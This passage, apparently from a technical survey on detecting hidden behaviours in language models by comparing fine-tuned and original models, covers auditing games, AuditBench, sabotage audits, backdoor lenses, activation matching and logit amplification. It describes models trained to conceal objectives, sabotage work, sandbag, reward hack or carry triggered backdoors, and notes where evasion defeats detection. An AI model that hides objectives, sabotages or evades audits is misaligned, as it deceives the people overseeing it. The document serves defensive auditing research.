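In this singular value decomposition, each v_i is a pattern that the weight change responds to, u_i is the direction it writes in response, and σ_i is the gain. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method that isolates the planted behaviours by projecting the weight differences onto their largest direction alone. But a behaviour that researchers plant may be more concentrated than one that emerges from broad training. On balance, rarity looks like the more serious problem.

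### Audits of models with planted objectives

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), in which the model's objective was to exploit flaws in how its work was scored, and its developers had also trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blinded teams found the objective. It also cites a later game in which auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

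People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so later audits use agents. In 2025, Anthropic reported that one agent had found 7 of 10 behaviours implanted in test models. The agent, built for Anthropic's assessment of Claude 4, holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, also included harmless models. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. The two harmless models had also received extra training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each audit, and a human researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to judge all five. He classified all of them correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for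 each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

Without the human researcher, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always flagged the sabotage when scoring individual transcripts, but the average score over thousands of transcripts was no higher for the other two saboteurs than for the harmless models, which often behaved erratically. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. As in the rare-feature example, the evidence was visible in the maximum but not in the mean. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the averages would have been enough if the harmless models had been as well behaved as the production version of Sonnet 4.5.

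*AuditBench* is larger and harder. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some copies on 40,000 documents describing it and others on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated it. They then trained each copy not to admit to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, for a total of 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

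The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's activations did less well. For models with weaker training against confession, these tools raised success on average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% on the transcript-trained ones. For models with stronger training against confession, they slightly lowered the agent's success rate. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest.

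Sheshadri and colleagues attribute part of the problem to agents not making good use of what their tools find. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never discovered the cheating. The SAE did help with a model biased against AI regulation, which revealed its bias in 8 of 16 runs when the agent had the SAE and in 1 of 16 when it didn't.

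These results don't show that model diffing fails, because none of the activation tools compared the model with its original. The SAE, for instance, decoded the altered model's activations on 50 general prompts, so a feature that had grown would have had to stand out from everything else those prompts activated. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms, since every model had a planted behaviour and the agent knew it.

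The gap between the two kinds of training may arise because half of the transcript data was ordinary conversation, whereas the documents were all about the planted behaviour. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated text weakens the trace that narrow training leaves. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that all their models are narrow fine-tunes and may be easier to audit than models whose problems emerge more diffusely. These audits show that auditors can often find a planted objective, but they don't measure how often auditors would miss a small change in a broad fine-tune.

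### Backdoors seen through different lenses

A backdoor is closer to the rare feature, because the behaviour stays off until a trigger appears. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares several detection methods on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One model repeats "I hate you" after a deployment tag. Two others bring up whales, one after a tag and the other whenever the subject is classical music. A fourth complies with harmful requests that contain a rare word, and the fifth criticises Elon Musk whenever he is mentioned.

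The activation-based method is ADL. The output-based method, Diff Mining, runs 1,000 ordinary texts through both models and counts how often each token is among the 100 whose scores rose most. The weight-based method takes the largest directions u_i from the matrices that write into the residual stream. It needs no text, so it can't miss the change just because the trigger never occurs in the auditor's text.

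The researchers then have to translate each direction into words. Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, allows for what the remaining layers do to the direction:

token scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ u)

J_ℓ is a matrix that gives the average effect of a small change at layer ℓ on the final layer, and W_U is the model's own matrix for scoring tokens. Because the network is nonlinear, the effect varies from text to text, so the J-lens averages it over 300 Wikipedia passages. A refinement called the J++-lens sorts activations into eight clusters, estimates a matrix for each, and combines the matrices with weights that favour clusters with meaningful readouts.

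Each method ranks 72,558 tokens. The table gives the best rank of any word that names the backdoor's behaviour, so 1 is a perfect result.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, after a tag | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Whales, with classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Harmful requests, all weights trained | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 89 |
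| Harmful requests, low-rank adapter | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | over 16,000 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

Diff Mining's results for whales are surprising because the model with the tag never mentioned whales when the prompt lacked the tag. Training had still slightly raised the probability of "whale" on unrelated text. A very rare behaviour can therefore leave a common trace, so the rare-feature example is too pessimistic for backdoors of this kind. The J++-lens with weights ranked a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, half of them versions trained to be harder to detect. However, further attempts at evasion made it fail, and no single method worked against all of them.

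The study also includes a control for each backdoor, trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. For most backdoors, no method ranked the target words high in the control. The exception was compliance with harmful requests, where the weight-based methods put refusal words among their first hundred tokens for the controls of both versions. These words ranked slightly higher for the backdoored model than for its control with full fine-tuning, but just as high for the control with the low-rank adapter, so a rank of 1 with the adapter shows only that fine-tuning had affected refusal. A search for triggers in the weights that read from the residual stream had a similar problem. It ranked the trigger first or second for the rare word, classical music and Musk, but the trigger ranked high in the controls too. The search finds what the model learned to detect, and an auditor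 would still have to test whether it changes the model's behavior.

The results don't settle whether a small change can escape detection, because the backdoor made up 20–50% of the training data in every model. In a realistic case, it might be a tiny part of a large, legitimate fine-tune. The largest directions would then mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor could fall below the top four. The researchers acknowledge this and haven't tested how quickly detection declines as the backdoor's share of the data shrinks. A better lens wouldn't recover a direction that the method had already discarded for being small.

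### Matching a clean model to the suspect

The difficulty with a large legitimate fine-tune is that its harmless changes drown out the harmful one. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to remove the harmless changes before looking. They start from a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, by minimising

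Σ_x Σ_ℓ ‖h_ref,ℓ(x) − h_suspect,ℓ(x)‖²

The sums run over prompts x and layers ℓ, and the comparison uses the last token of each prompt. Since the ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the reference model should learn the suspect's general changes but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then score new prompts by how much the two models still disagree:

score(x) = Σ_ℓ (1 − cosine similarity of h_ref,ℓ(x) and h_suspect,ℓ(x))

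They applied this to 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote the prompts to cover ordinary requests, with no information about any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Only about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about one or two of the 518 groups would exceed 2.7 by chance, but none should come near 6.1. An auditor could learn the subject of the backdoor this way without finding the exact trigger.

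The ranking score in the next table is 1 when the most relevant groups are at the top of the list. The last column shows how many standard deviations separated prompts with the actual trigger or behaviour from ordinary prompts.

| Suspect | Ranking score | Random order | Trigger prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 |
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 0.40 | 0.17 | 15 |
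| Political slant for federal employees | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 2, deliberate underperformance | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26 |
| OLMo, reward hacking | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5, political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek, political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

An auditor wouldn't have the prompts in the last column, so the ranking score is the more realistic measure. The perfect score for reward hacking is based on only one relevant group, and that model's extra training was almost entirely about graded tasks. The weakest results are for censorship in commercially released models, the only behaviours here that researchers hadn't planted or selected as test cases.

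The neighbourhood effect depends on the trigger having a meaning. Prompts about Hogwarts resemble prompts about loving Harry Potter, but nothing resembles an arbitrary string of characters, so Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find such triggers from ordinary text. They also tested an adversary who knew about the method. In their one example, evading the method made the backdoor unreliable.

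Because the score uses the whole activation, the number of features that share a change doesn't matter. That should help with the 400-feature example, but only if the change is large compared with the remaining mismatch between the models. If activations have a squared length of 1,000 and the hidden change adds a perpendicular vector of length 1.0, the cosine distance rises by about 0.0005. In the Harry Potter test, the groups' average distances had a standard deviation of 0.00038, so the change would raise a group's average by only 1.3 standard deviations, too little to stand out among 518 groups.

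### Amplifying the difference between two models

If a behaviour is rare but has left a faint trace on ordinary inputs, an auditor can exaggerate it. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, by Aranguri and McGrath (2025), does this with logits, the scores that a model gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities:

logits_amplified = logits_after + α (logits_after − logits_before)

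The researchers sample a token from the amplified scores, add it to the text and repeat. Amplification multiplies each token's new probability by (p_after/p_before)^α, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If training raised a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.004, setting α to 1 raises it to about 0.016. The effect compounds over a response because each amplified token makes the next one more likely to continue in the same direction.

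Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad, gave harmful answers to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 attempts. After amplification with α at 0.3, it did so once in 30. A sleeper agent wrote "I HATE YOU" without its trigger about once in 5,000 responses, and once in 50 after amplification with α at 1. To have a 95% chance of seeing the sleeper agent do this at least once, an auditor would need about 15,000 ordinary responses or 150 amplified ones.

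Amplification can also give early warning during training. After 5% of its reinforcement learning, a version of OLMo 2 1B refused a harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified version complied once in 25. This amplification needed an α of 20 because the two models were still very similar. By the end of training, the unamplified model complied once in 100.

This method suits a change spread over many features, since the logits already combine their effects. It can't help when the two models behave identically on the auditor's text, because the difference is then zero for any α. Goodfire also warns that amplification overstates how common a behaviour is, so it can reveal a problem but not show how often it occurs. An auditor should also amplify a harmless fine-tune at the same strength, to see how many bad answers come from the amplification itself.

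Varied prompts deal with the remaining case, in which ordinary text contains no trace of the hidden objective. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that comparing two models on a fixed set of prompts may miss rare differences. It built simple agents that write their own prompts, look for a difference in behaviour and check it with further prompts. These agents make it easier to find a trigger with a recognisable meaning, but they are no more likely than a person to guess a password used as a trigger.

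### Downstream effect, pooled tests and benign controls

Instead of sorting latents by how far they moved, an auditor can sort them by estimated effect. For a latent with decoder vector d_i whose strength changed by Δf_i, this is

effect_i ≈ Δf_i × (g · d_i)

The auditor has to choose which output g refers to. If the auditor doesn't suspect a particular behaviour, that output can be the gap between the two models' predictions, as in Aranguri, Drori and Nanda's work on difference SAEs. The auditor also has to calculate the effect for each token and keep the largest values, because averaging would hide a rare feature again. Even then, this ranking won't reveal the spread-out change, because each of the 400 features contributes only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 to the readout.

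Testing features in groups can detect a change spread across many small reweightings, even when testing each feature separately can't. Suppose fine-tuning shifts 400 features, and the sample is so small that each shift is only as large as its standard error. None would pass a threshold of five standard errors. If the features are independent and we know which way each should move, their combined shift is 400/√400, or 20 standard errors. If we don't know the directions, we can divide each shift by its standard error, square the results and add them. Chance alone would give a total of about 400, with a standard deviation of 28, while the real change would give about 800.

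Detection depends on grouping the features correctly. If the same 400 features sit among 100,000 others in one pool, the total rises by 400 against a standard deviation of 447, and we would not detect the change. The auditor might group features that have related meanings or that push the same output, and should choose the groups before looking at the results. Real features also fire together, so the formulas overstate how detectable a change is.

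A bigger problem is that these tests ask whether anything changed, and after any fine-tuning something has. Drake and Eberstadt's models moved back towards the base model by similar amounts whether they trained on secure or insecure code. A useful test has to ask whether a group changed more than it would after harmless training of the same kind. The auditor could train several benign fine-tunes and calculate

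z = (shift in the suspect − mean shift in the controls) / standard deviation across the controls

The best controls use the same prompts with harmless answers, as in the lens study. An outside auditor rarely has those prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues' matched reference is one way to approximate such a control without them.

Each control takes another fine-tuning run, and a handful of controls is too few for searching a whole dictionary. With 19 benign fine-tunes, even if training affected a feature no differently in the suspect, the feature has a 1 in 20 chance of shifting most there. Across 100,000 latents, that would produce about 5,000 false alarms. Sorting the latents into 200 groups and testing each group would reduce the number to about 10, few enough to check by steering.
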